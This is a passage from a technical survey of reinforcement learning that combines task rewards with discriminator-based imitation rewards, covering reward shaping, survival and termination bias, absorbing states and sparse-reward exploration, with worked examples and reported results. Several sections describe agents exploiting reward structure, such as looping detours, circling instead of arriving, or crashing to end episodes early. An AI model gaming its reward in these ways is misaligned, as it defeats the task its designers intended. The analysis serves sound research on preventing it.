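Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the result with a bicycle that receives −1 per step and 100 at its destination, without discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat them forever instead of arriving. A potential that rises by 3 per step towards the destination also adds 3 for a step forward but subtracts 3 for a step back, so the round trip earns −2, as it did without shaping.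 Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal but not punished for driving away, circled its starting point at a radius of 20–50 metres.

Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping therefore gives the agent a better starting guess about which states are valuable, and experience later corrects it.

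Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. The designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out.

A discriminator reward that favours imitation cannot be potential-based. If it were, a perfect imitator and an agent that moved at random would collect the same total discriminator reward from the same starting state. The discriminator reward is useful because these totals differ, and the difference can change which policy is best. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) warns that a policy that does well under a learned discriminator reward may do poorly under the original reward. As a remedy, it adds a training loss that pulls the learned reward towards the true rewards when the demonstrations include them.

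Designers can also turn demonstrations into a potential. Kang and colleagues describe a 2015 method that does this by modelling demonstrators' behaviour with Gaussian distributions. Such a potential helps the agent find the task reward, but it gives the agent no lasting reason to move as the demonstrator does. It is therefore unsuitable when the designer wants the finished agent to have a particular style.

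Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found an imitation reward that does preserve the best policy, under a strong assumption about the expert. The expert must be "soft-optimal", choosing each action with probability exp(Q − V). Here Q is the long-run value of the action, V is the value of the state, and both include a bonus for keeping behaviour random. Since Q is the true reward plus the expected value of the next state, taking logarithms gives

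log π_E(a|s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + expected V(s′),

where π_E(a|s) is the expert's probability of choosing action a in state s. This is the true reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential (their episodes have a fixed length and no discounting). Adding c times it to the task reward gives (1 + c) × r plus shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The discriminator's log-odds contain this quantity along with two others:

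log(p/q) = log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s) + log[d_E(s)/d(s)],

where π is the agent's policy, and d_E(s) and d(s) are the expert's and the agent's rates of visiting state s. The term −log π(a|s) rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, and the ratio of visiting rates rewards it for going where the expert goes more often than it does. So even with a soft-optimal expert, the log-odds reward can change the best policy.

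### When the change costs performance

If the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the task, adding the penalty is harmless. That policy has the highest possible task reward and a divergence of zero, so it maximises the sum for every c. If several policies are optimal, the penalty selects the one that behaves like the demonstrator.

Even when the demonstrator is imperfect, the policy that maximises the sum gets at least the demonstrator's task reward. Copying the demonstrator exactly would give that reward with no penalty, so the maximising policy's total must be at least as high, and because its penalty cannot be negative, its task reward must be too. The same comparison with the best policy for the task shows that the maximising policy's task reward falls short of the best by at most c times the best policy's divergence from the demonstrator. In the example with A and B, the best policy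 always does B and has a divergence of 2.3, so at c = 0.2 the shortfall can be at most 0.46. The actual shortfall is 0.06.

Both limits assume that training finds the best policy for the sum, and the guarantee of matching the demonstrator also assumes that the agent can do everything the demonstrator does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019), Jing, Ma and colleagues tested penalty methods on simulated robots, using a single trajectory from a partly trained agent as the demonstration. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the demonstrator scored 1,942 and Kang and colleagues' discriminator-based method scored −69. A penalty based on a fixed statistical distance scored −3,711, or −117 when its weight shrank during training.

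Jing and colleagues conclude that a penalty based on imperfect demonstrations misleads the agent. They prove that it can move the optimum away from the best policy for the task, but that alone cannot explain scores so far below the demonstrator's. Unstable training and the difficulty of estimating a whole distribution from one trajectory probably both played a large part. The agents also trained on a sparse reward for covering some distance but were scored on the environment's original dense reward, so an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

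Jing and colleagues instead use a constraint. The demonstrations affect learning only when the agent's distance from the demonstrator exceeds a limit; otherwise, the agent maximises the task reward alone. If the best policy lies within the limit, the constraint does not change what is optimal. This method scored 2,646 on Ant. The designer does not know the right limit in advance, so Jing and colleagues start with a small one and steadily increase it. On a simulated cheetah, too large a limit made the demonstrations almost irrelevant, and too small a limit hurt the final performance.

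A penalty can also hurt performance when the agent has abilities the demonstrator lacks. Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, consider a grid where the expert moves only horizontally and vertically but the learner can also move diagonally. The discriminator easily classifies diagonal moves as the learner's and penalises them, even when they are optimal. Suppose the goal is five squares up and five to the right, reaching it gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. Moving diagonally takes 5 steps instead of 10 and raises the discounted task reward from 0.904 to 0.951. If each diagonal move incurs the full penalty c, the five discounted penalties total about 4.9c, so the diagonal route is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.01.

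Even a mediocre demonstrator can be much better than an untrained agent. Kang and colleagues prove that demonstrations help, assuming that early in training the demonstrator's actions are better than the current policy's by some margin. This margin shrinks as the agent improves, while the penalty keeps the same weight, which is one reason to change c during training.

### A derivation from probability

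Kinose and Taniguchi (2019), in *Integration of Imitation Learning using GAIL and Reinforcement Learning using Task-achievement Rewards*, argue that most combinations of the two kinds of learning are heuristic, and derive the sum from a probabilistic model. They build on an approach called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of inferring what probably happened:

1. At each step, an imaginary yes-or-no variable records whether the action was optimal for the task. Its probability of being "yes" is exp(r).
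2. Another variable records whether the action was optimal as imitation, with probability D.
3. The two variables are independent given the state and action, so the probability of two yeses is exp(r) × D.
4. The agent assumes that every answer in the episode was "yes" and infers which actions it probably took.

Taking the logarithm of exp(r) × D gives r + log D. A standard approximation to the inference in the last step then leads to a policy that maximises

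the expected sum of r + log D − log π(a|s),

where −log π(a|s) again rewards randomness. The task and discriminator rewards have equal weight, so c = 1.

The assumption that exp(r) is a probability fails for Kinose and Taniguchi's own task reward, which is 1 on success, because exp(1) is about 2.72. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step fixes this. The subtraction doesn't change the best policy in their experiments, because every episode lasts 100 steps, but it could if the agent were able to end an episode early.

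The independence assumption is harder to defend, because resembling the demonstrator and succeeding are closely related when the demonstrator is good at the task. Multiplying the two probabilities then partly counts the same evidence twice. D is the probability that a sample came from the demonstrator, so it measures optimality only if the demonstrator is optimal. The model also treats D as fixed for each action, although D changes whenever the policy does.

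If neither A nor B earns a task reward, an agent that maximises log D − log π(a|s) against the best possible discriminator does B 30% of the time, although the demonstrator does it 10% of the time. The full-strength bonus for randomness, −log π(a|s), pulls the policy towards an even split.

The equal weights are also arbitrary, because the model does not fix the units of the task reward r. Measuring r in units ten times smaller would make it ten times as important relative to log D, so choosing the scale of r still amounts to choosing c.

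The method nevertheless worked well in simulation. Kinose and Taniguchi trained a seven-joint robot arm to push an object, strike a ball and throw a ball, and scored each agent by the number of steps out of 100 on which the goal condition held. On the striking task, with five demonstrations, the expert scored 41, GAIL 22 and the combined method 73. The agent did well even though the derivation assumes an optimal demonstrator, which this one clearly was not. With a single demonstration, the combined method scored only 20, while an agent that started with behavioural cloning and then learned from the task reward alone scored 31.

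Its score on the striking task also fell from 73 with five demonstrations to 68 with fifteen. Kinose and Taniguchi suspect that imitating a suboptimal expert limited the agent's performance, and suggest reducing the weight on imitation as learning progresses. The drop is only weak evidence for their explanation, because the expert's score also fell slightly, from 41 to 39, and the results don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

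## Incentives to prolong or end an episode

Many episodes have no fixed length. An episode may end when a walking robot falls or when a robot arm completes its task. Ending the episode is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of zero at every later step. If the reward at each step is positive, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, which researchers call survival bias. If it is negative, the agent gains by ending the episode early, which they call termination bias. A discriminator reward can create either bias regardless of what the discriminator has learned, since −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative.

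### A detour that pays

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal. The expert moves from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent moves from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again, and then to the goal.

The expert takes two steps and the agent takes four. Counting how often each step occurs gives the rates p and q, and the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q):

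| Step | Expert's share (p) | Agent's share (q) | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 | −0.405 | 0.693 |

With −log(1 − D) as the reward and γ = 0.99, the two routes earn

expert's route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44.

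The agent gets a higher return by not imitating the expert. Stepping back gives no reward, but it lets the agent collect the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ a second time. The final step then comes two steps later, which reduces its value by about 2%. The direct route would give a higher return only if the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ were less than about 2% of the reward for the final step, and it is 63%. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

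Retraining the discriminator doesn't help much. If the agent makes n detours per episode, D stays at 1/2 for the step from s₁ to s₂, and the reward for the final step is log(n + 2), which is only 4.6 at 100 detours. An agent at s₂ that loops forever collects 0.693 every second step, for a discounted total of 0.99 × 0.693/(1 − 0.99²) = 34.5.

This is consistent with the result that −log(1 − D) reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert, because that result assumes that all episodes have the same length, as Orsini and colleagues point out. The divergence compares the proportions of different behaviours, while the agent's return is a sum that has more terms in a longer episode.

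The problem also occurs with more than three states. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) considers a discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. An agent that stops just short of the goal and alternates between expert and non-expert actions receives a higher return than the expert whenever the discount factor γ is at least 0.618, however long the route is.

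### Adding a reward for reaching the goal

Now suppose the agent also receives a task reward G on reaching the goal, and the discriminator reward has relative weight c. At s₂, finishing is worth G + 1.099c and looping forever is worth 34.5c. With the discriminator held fixed, even a single detour stops paying only when finishing is worth more than looping forever:

G > c × (0.99 × 0.693/0.0199 − 1.099) ≈ 33c.

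A success reward of 1 with equal weights (c = 1) is far too small. For G = 1 to be enough, c would have to be below 0.03, giving the discriminator less than 3% of the total weight. The threshold also depends heavily on the discount factor and is only 2.2c at γ = 0.9.

A penalty for each step is much more effective than a goal reward, because the agent incurs it again for every step of delay, whereas delay only slightly shrinks the goal reward. If the penalty is k per step, looping forever incurs a total discounted penalty of 100k and finishing incurs k. Even without a goal reward, finishing therefore gives the higher return once k exceeds about 0.34c.

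### Rewards that favour quitting

With log D, every extra step adds a negative reward, so the direct route in the three-state example is better than the detour even without a goal reward. But if the agent can also end the episode by failing, these negative rewards can give it an incentive to fail early.

Suppose the expert's route takes 50 steps and D is 1/2 on each. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of log D, following the route gives a discounted return of −27.4. If the agent instead ends the episode immediately by knocking a block off the table, and the discriminator gives this action a D of 0.01, the return is −4.6. Without a goal reward, quitting is therefore better. Finishing becomes better only if the goal reward G exceeds about 37c. An ideal discriminator would prevent this problem by giving D = 0 to an ending the expert never chooses, which makes the penalty infinite, but a real discriminator's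 penalty is finite.

The log-odds reward can be positive or negative, and Jena and colleagues call rewards with this property neutral. In the three-state example, the expert's route earns 0.686 under this reward, while the detour would earn only 0.673 even if the step back carried no penalty. Jena and colleagues also show that looping never earns more than following the expert if the discriminator gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other.

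In practice the rewards are rarely so balanced. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert and gives mostly negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. If the log-odds are −2 at every step, the total discriminator reward is −79 for the 50-step route and −2 for quitting immediately. The goal reward would have to be about 126c to make up the difference.

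### When the bias helps

Survival bias can help in tasks where the agent needs to keep the episode going. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping forward, and the episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so the reward −log(1 − D) was the same positive value at every step. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and higher than the score from behavioural cloning.

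Termination bias can be just as useful when completing the task ends the episode. In a gridworld where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early, Jena and colleagues' agent reached it every time with a constant negative reward of log 0.5.

A good score may therefore be weak evidence that an agent imitates well. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced two small tasks to detect the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is 1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when the reward was 1 and did worse than random when it was −1. A third implementation succeeded only when the reward was −1, where ending early is right. Knowing which algorithm was used is therefore not enough to tell which way an implementation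 is biased.

Wang concludes from comparing eight reward formulas that survival bias may be less widespread, and termination bias more common, than people had thought. Both the log-odds reward and log D failed on three of the six tasks (Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), and in all three, falling can end the episode. But most of the six tasks involve moving without falling, so survival bias would improve the scores of −log(1 − D). The learning algorithm also mattered, since on another walking task the log-odds reward did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3, both standard algorithms.

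### A reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by learning a reward for what happens after an episode ends. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are zero. They add it to the demonstrations as well as to the agent's episodes, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes end too. The return from the last real step becomes

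r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing) + γ² × r(absorbing) + …

In the three-state example, the shares of behaviour must now include time after the episode ends, with later steps discounted. At γ = 0.99, the expert spends 98.0% of its discounted time in the absorbing state, and the agent that makes one detour spends 96.1%. The best discriminator gives the absorbing state a D of 0.505, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.703 at every step there. The reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ drops to 0.409 because the agent makes this move more often than the expert. The direct route now has a discounted return of 70.0, and the detour 69.0. Finishing late delays the absorbing state's rewards, so the agent no longer needs a goal reward as an incentive to finish.

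The same change helps when survival is the aim. If the expert never falls, its demonstrations contain no absorbing states, so the discriminator learns to assign those states a low D. With log D or the log-odds reward, the agent then receives a large negative reward at every step after a fall, instead of a reward of zero.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. The arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while the full method learned quickly. The published pseudocode for the full method uses the log-odds reward, so the two agents may have differed in their reward formula as well as in how they treated the end of an episode.

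Orsini and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing the formulas with and without the absorbing state. Half of their ten tasks have episodes of variable length, and in these tasks longer episodes go with better behaviour. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, which suggests that much of it came from the reward's sign. They call absorbing states "crucial" when episode length varies.

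In theory, the value of the absorbing state can be calculated instead of learned, because a constant reward r received forever is worth r/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable in practice, probably because any change in the discriminator's output is multiplied by 100 when γ is 0.99. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation work by fixing the rewards. Its method has no separate discriminator and learns the long-run value of actions directly, as if every demonstrated step received a fixed maximum reward and every step by the agent a fixed minimum. With rewards of 1 and −1 and the same γ, an ending in the demonstrations is worth 100 and an ending in the agent's data is worth −100. In a test task where a moving point has to reach a green area and entering a red area ends the episode, the method reached the green area consistently, unlike an earlier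 method that valued endings at zero.

### Several ways to end

Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state cannot distinguish success from failure. The three-state example shows why this could matter. Nearly all of the 70.0 comes from the absorbing state, which looks the same however the agent got there. Suppose a second exit from s₂ also ends the episode, but the expert never uses it. Even if the discriminator gives this exit a reward of zero, the agent loses only 0.7, or 1% of the return, by taking it. A task reward given only at the real goal would increase this loss to 1.7 with G = 1 and c = 1.

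Their experiments used imitation rewards alone, on five gridworlds. In the first two (Empty and DoorKey), only reaching the goal ends the episode early. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, touching lava also ends it. The agents succeeded in these shares of episodes:

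| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant log 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Log-odds | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The absorbing-state method scored 26% on GoToDoor, about what an agent would achieve by opening a door at random, which is consistent with the objection. The log-odds reward did best overall, but each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so its lead over log D is uncertain. The agent's goal in all five tasks is to finish, and Wang's results show that the same reward can fail in survival tasks.

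Jena and colleagues also object that the absorbing state requires changing the environment's software, which may not be possible, and that learning its reward takes extra experience. In their tests, the method was slower than the other methods that succeeded. However, they used their own version, which learns only from recent behaviour, while the original reuses old experience and needed about a tenth as many interactions as earlier methods. Their result suggests that the absorbing state slows learning, but not that the original algorithm is slow.

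### Survival bonuses and fall penalties

Designers often correct these incentives by hand, with a bonus for each step the agent survives or a penalty for falling. Suppose the bonus is b, the penalty is P, and the discriminator reward averages d per step. If the episode could otherwise go on forever, continuing is better than falling when

b + c × d + (1 − γ) × P > 0.

At γ = 0.99, a fall penalty of 100 has the same effect as a bonus of 1 per step. If the log-odds reward averages −2 early in training and c is 1, staying upright is worthwhile only with a bonus above 2 per step or a fall penalty above 200. As the agent's movements improve, d rises and the same bonus becomes larger than necessary.

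A positive discriminator reward acts as a survival bonus. For most movements, Peng and colleagues end an animated character's episode when any part of its body except the feet touches the ground, but they make an exception for movements such as rolling. The rule comes from *DeepMimic* (2018), where a fallen character gets zero reward for the rest of the episode, which discourages falling. Peng and colleagues' style reward is between 0 and 1 at every step. At γ = 0.99, a fall can therefore lose the character up to 100 in discounted style reward before weighting, so the style reward also encourages the character to stay upright.

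A survival bonus does harm when the agent is supposed to finish. In the three-state example, a bonus of b per step raises the required goal reward from 33c to 33c + 99b, so even a bonus of 0.1 adds almost 10. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead penalize every step in robot manipulation tasks that end on success. They do this by subtracting the largest possible reward from their learned reward, which is not based on a discriminator. The penalty gives the agent a reason to finish, but it is safe only if the agent has no easier way to end the episode than succeeding.

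Hand-written rewards have the same problem even without a discriminator. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines a pendulum that has to stay upright, in episodes that end if it tips too far. When every step is penalized, tipping over quickly becomes a false optimum. A penalty for ending the episode or a bonus for surviving fixes this but needs tuning, so the paper recommends rewards that are never negative. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports what may be another case. A robot arm had to avoid pillars, with a small penalty for every step. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, one policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Termination bias would explain this, though the paper does not identify a cause. In the final design, the arm can pass through the pillars but is penalized for every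 step inside one.

Survival bonuses are still common in robotics. *HuMBLE* (2026), on humanoid robots, uses one to discourage ending episodes early and to keep the total reward positive. Choosing the size of the bonus is harder with a discriminator, because the bonus has to offset a reward that changes during training.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with simulated traffic in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*. The vehicles learn from the log-odds reward, and an episode ends for any vehicle that crashes or leaves the road. The discriminator usually classifies simulated driving correctly, so the average reward is negative and a vehicle can avoid further negative rewards by crashing. Earlier work added a bonus of 5 to the reward at every step. With the 2025 paper's discount factor of 0.95, a vehicle that crashes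 then loses future bonuses with a discounted total of up to 95. But rewards fall as the discriminator improves, so a fixed bonus leaves less incentive to survive. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the bonus after each round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. For one driving model, this reduced the share of vehicles that crashed from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another.

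They argue that adding a constant leaves the best behaviour under the discriminator unchanged, but this is true only if the agent cannot affect the length of the episode. In their tests, raising the target reduced crashes and at first also brought the vehicles closer to where the real drivers had been. Beyond a target of about 9 on one dataset, the position error rose again, because the vehicles had begun to put safety ahead of driving like people.

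## Sparse task rewards: the discriminator as a guide to exploration

When the task reward is almost always zero, an untrained agent can learn only from the discriminator reward. Until the agent's first success, the weighted sum is λ times the discriminator reward, so the agent does pure imitation learning for any λ above zero. If the demonstrations succeed at the task, imitation gradually takes the agent to states where it receives the task reward. The agent can then learn from both rewards and may improve on the demonstrator.

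Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only after ten correct decisions in a row, each with four options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). An agent that makes the demonstrator's correct choice 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of its attempts (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107), so even rough imitation is useful. Imitation is also easier to learn than the task, because the discriminator scores each decision separately, while the task reward depends on all ten.

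From then on, the agent improves mainly by departing slightly from what the demonstrator did. If two of the ten decisions are unnecessary, an agent that skips one by accident succeeds sooner and gets a higher discounted reward. A completely different route that also takes ten decisions remains at least as hard to find as at the start.

### Six tasks for a robot arm

Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested the combination on six manipulation tasks. They trained a policy to set a simulated robot arm's joint velocities based on camera images and joint readings. For each task, they recorded 30 demonstrations with a 3D motion controller in less than half an hour.

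The task reward changed only when the arm moved to another stage of the task. In stacking, the arm received 0.125 per step for reaching the first block, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. These rewards give more guidance than a single reward for success, but no guidance on how to get from one stage to the next. The discriminator reward was −log(1 − D), clipped at 10. Every episode of a task had the same length, so the agent could not gain reward by making an episode longer or shorter.

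Zhu and colleagues compared an agent with equal weights (λ = 0.5) to one with only the task reward (λ = 0) and one with only the discriminator reward (λ = 1). The three agents had the same networks and other settings, and the results are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Steps per episode | Highest task reward per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 100 | 1 | Task reward alone did about as well as both |
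| Stacking two blocks | 500 | 1 | Both rewards did best, then task reward alone |
| Clearing two blocks off a table | 1,000 | 2 | Task reward alone learned faster, but both did best in the end |
| Clearing a toy and a box off a table | 500 | 2 | Both did best, then task reward alone |
| Pouring | 500 | 0.1 per sphere poured | Both did best, then imitation alone |
| Sorting toys into two boxes | 1,000 | 1 per toy in the right box | Both did best, then task reward alone |

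Lifting takes at most five seconds, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent moving randomly finds the reward often enough without help. The discriminator made little difference on this task, where exploration was easy, which fits the idea that it mainly helps with exploration.

In the task with two blocks to clear, the agent trained with both rewards eventually found a strategy that the human demonstrators had not used. Zhu and colleagues say that imitation gave contradictory signals at first, and that the task reward then guided the policy to the better strategy. This explains the slow start, but not why the agent trained with only the task reward, which had no contradictory signals, ended up with lower returns.

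Pouring was the only task where imitation alone did better than the task reward alone. People found it hard to demonstrate even after long practice, but the simulator used small spheres instead of liquid, and a movement that looks like pouring usually gets some of them into the other container. Zhu and colleagues suspect that 30 demonstrations were too few to teach an imitator to handle the varied objects and contacts in the other tasks.

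The agents trained with both rewards also earned higher returns than the human demonstrators. This comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the demonstrators had to use an awkward controller. The task reward also accumulates at every step, so an agent that does the same thing faster gets a higher return.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhu and colleagues changed one at a time on the stacking task. Agents that learned to stack had average returns above 400. Removing either reward left the agent with a return between 200 and 300, which they describe as learning only to lift. (Lifting alone can earn at most 0.25 × 500 = 125, so these agents may have stacked in some episodes.)

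Returns fell to the same range when the discriminator's inputs included the state of the arm, which led it to rely on irrelevant details of how the arm moved. In the full method, its inputs were only the positions of the two blocks relative to the gripper. Leaving the demonstrator's actions out of the inputs did not hurt performance, which suggests that demonstrations from a different body could also work.

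The policies transferred only partly to a real arm. Without further training on the robot, the lifting policy succeeded in 64% of 25 trials and the stacking policy in 35% of 20. The arm at least lifted the block in 80% of the stacking trials.

### Starting partway through the task

Zhu and colleagues used the demonstrations both for the discriminator reward and to provide starting states for many training episodes. They grouped these states by stage of the task, then picked a stage at random and a state within it, so an episode of stacking could begin with the block already in the gripper. As in Popov and colleagues' earlier experiments, this lets an agent practise the last stage before it has learned the first.

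All three agents in the table had these starting states, so the differences between them come from the rewards. A fourth agent, which received only the task reward and always started from ordinary initial states, learned very slowly. Adding the demonstrated starting states made a pronounced difference, so much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from those states rather than from the discriminator.

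None of the four agents was trained with both rewards from ordinary starting states, so the comparison cannot show whether the discriminator reward would have been enough to get the arm through the early stages. The question matters for training on real robots because a simulator can place a block in the gripper instantly, while a real robot needs a person or another controller to do it.

### One imperfect demonstration

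Kang and colleagues designed *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations* for sparse rewards and tested it without starting episodes from demonstrated states. Its objective combines the task return, the Jensen–Shannon penalty described earlier, and a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Early in training, the penalty pushes the agent to explore near the demonstrations.

Their theoretical case rests on the advantage of an action, which is how much more return it leads to than the current policy's average action in the same state. They assume that, early in training, the demonstrator's actions have an average advantage of at least δ over the agent's. They then extend a standard lower bound on the return after a policy update. Compared with the standard bound, theirs adds

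δ/(1 − γ)

and subtracts

8γβε/(1 − γ)².

Here β is the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent and the demonstrator in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage under the demonstrator's policy. At γ = 0.99, the added term is larger only if β is below about 0.0013 × δ/ε. An untrained agent is usually much further from the demonstrator than that, since β can be as high as 0.69. The assumption about δ is most plausible early in training, but that is also when the bound is least likely to guarantee an improvement. The theorem gives a reason to expect demonstrations to help, but little practical guarantee that they will.

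The experiments provide stronger support. Kang and colleagues took eight simulated control tasks and, in seven of them, replaced the usual dense reward with a sparse one, such as 1 for each unit of distance a robot moved forward. Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a ball, had a sparse reward to begin with. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent: 15 trajectories for Reacher and a single one for each of the other tasks. The scores below use the original dense rewards, except for Reacher:

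| Task | Demonstration | Agent trained on dense reward | Agent with sparse and discriminator rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −165 | −98.8 | −98.4 ± 9.4 |
| CartPole | 49 | 500 | 500 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 ± 264 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 ± 647 |
| Walker2d | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 ± 395 |
| Double Pendulum | 520 | 8,400 | 9,116 ± 1,291 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 ± 2,015 |
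| Reacher | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 ± 0.34 |

The combined agent did far better than the demonstration on every task except Reacher, where the difference was small. It roughly matched the agent trained on dense rewards, and its lead exceeded the reported spread only on Walker2d. Of the other methods, ordinary reinforcement learning on the sparse reward almost always failed. HalfCheetah was an exception, probably because its episodes never end early, so even a random agent eventually covers some distance. GAIL alone solved CartPole but only matched the poor demonstration on Mountain Car. On Humanoid, none of the other methods reached even the demonstrator's level.

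These conditions favour imitation. The demonstrator had the same body as the agent and had learned from the dense reward, so its demonstration carried some of that reward's information to the agent. A reward for every unit of distance is also much easier to find than one for a finished stack of blocks, because a robot can start collecting it after one good step.

### Demonstrators with different actions

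Matching a demonstrator is harder when the agent cannot move in the same way. Żołna and colleagues studied this mismatch in two grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, with no intermediate rewards, and no agent learned from it alone. Agents moved in one of four styles: one square horizontally or vertically, one square in any direction (like a chess king), a chess knight's jump, or a longer-range style that includes the knight's jumps. Pairing every expert style with every learner style gave 16 combinations.

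The discriminator received states but not actions. When given two consecutive states, it could infer the action from the change in position. A knight never moves to a neighbouring square, so if the expert always does, the discriminator can identify the knight after one move, however sensible its route. In the eight combinations where the expert and learner had no moves in common, the learner's success rate with this two-state discriminator never exceeded 5%.

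Żołna and colleagues fixed this by changing which states the discriminator compared. In one version, it received two states separated by a random time gap, so the pair showed progress across the map more than the type of move. In another, it scored every pair of states in the episode, and the researchers replaced the lowest scores with the average, assuming these scores reflected different moves rather than a bad route.

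They also had the agent imitate less often as it succeeded more. Before each episode, they dropped the discriminator reward with a probability equal to the agent's recent success rate, so an agent that succeeded 90% of the time imitated in only a tenth of its episodes. The agent received an extra input indicating whether the discriminator reward was on, so it could learn to behave differently in each case. To avoid survival bias, they shifted the discriminator reward so that it was not always positive.

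With both changes, learners did very well even when they shared no moves with the expert, and on the fully visible map some outperformed the expert. When the learner had all the expert's moves and more, dropping the discriminator reward cut steps to the goal by about 15%. In a 3D maze, where the expert could press only one button at a time, dropping it cut steps by about 10% for a learner with the same restriction and by up to half for a learner that could not turn left. Dropping it made no difference to learners with a success rate near zero, because they almost never had an episode without it.

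The method needed only 30 demonstrations in the maze, but in the grid worlds it needed 1,000 when the agent could see only the squares around it and 10,000 when it could see the whole map. Seeing more of the map makes the task easier for the agent, but it also helps the discriminator memorise the demonstrators' maps.

### When demonstrations become a trap

If the demonstrations never reach the task reward, imitation can make success less likely. In the example with ten decisions, suppose the demonstrator gets the first six right and the last four wrong. An agent that reaches the seventh decision and then chooses at random succeeds once in 4⁴, or 256, attempts. An agent that instead copies the demonstrator's wrong choices 80% of the time, and splits the rest evenly between the other three options, succeeds once in about 50,000. Lowering λ does not help while the task reward is still zero,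 because only the discriminator reward differs between policies.

Demonstrations that succeed by a poor method cause a different problem. With any fixed positive weight on the penalty for differing from the demonstrator, the agent tends to settle short of the best policy for the task. Jing and colleagues explain that the slope of the task return is zero at the best policy, so a small change there makes almost no difference to the return. The penalty usually still has a slope at that point, so a small step back towards the demonstrator increases the total objective.

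Their constraint removes this pull because the demonstrations stop affecting the agent once it is close enough to them. On the four-legged Ant, the constrained agent outscored the demonstrator. An agent with only the sparse task reward scored −2,333, and one that only imitated scored 968, about half the demonstrator's score. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) describes another method with a hard limit on divergence from the expert that also loosens during training.

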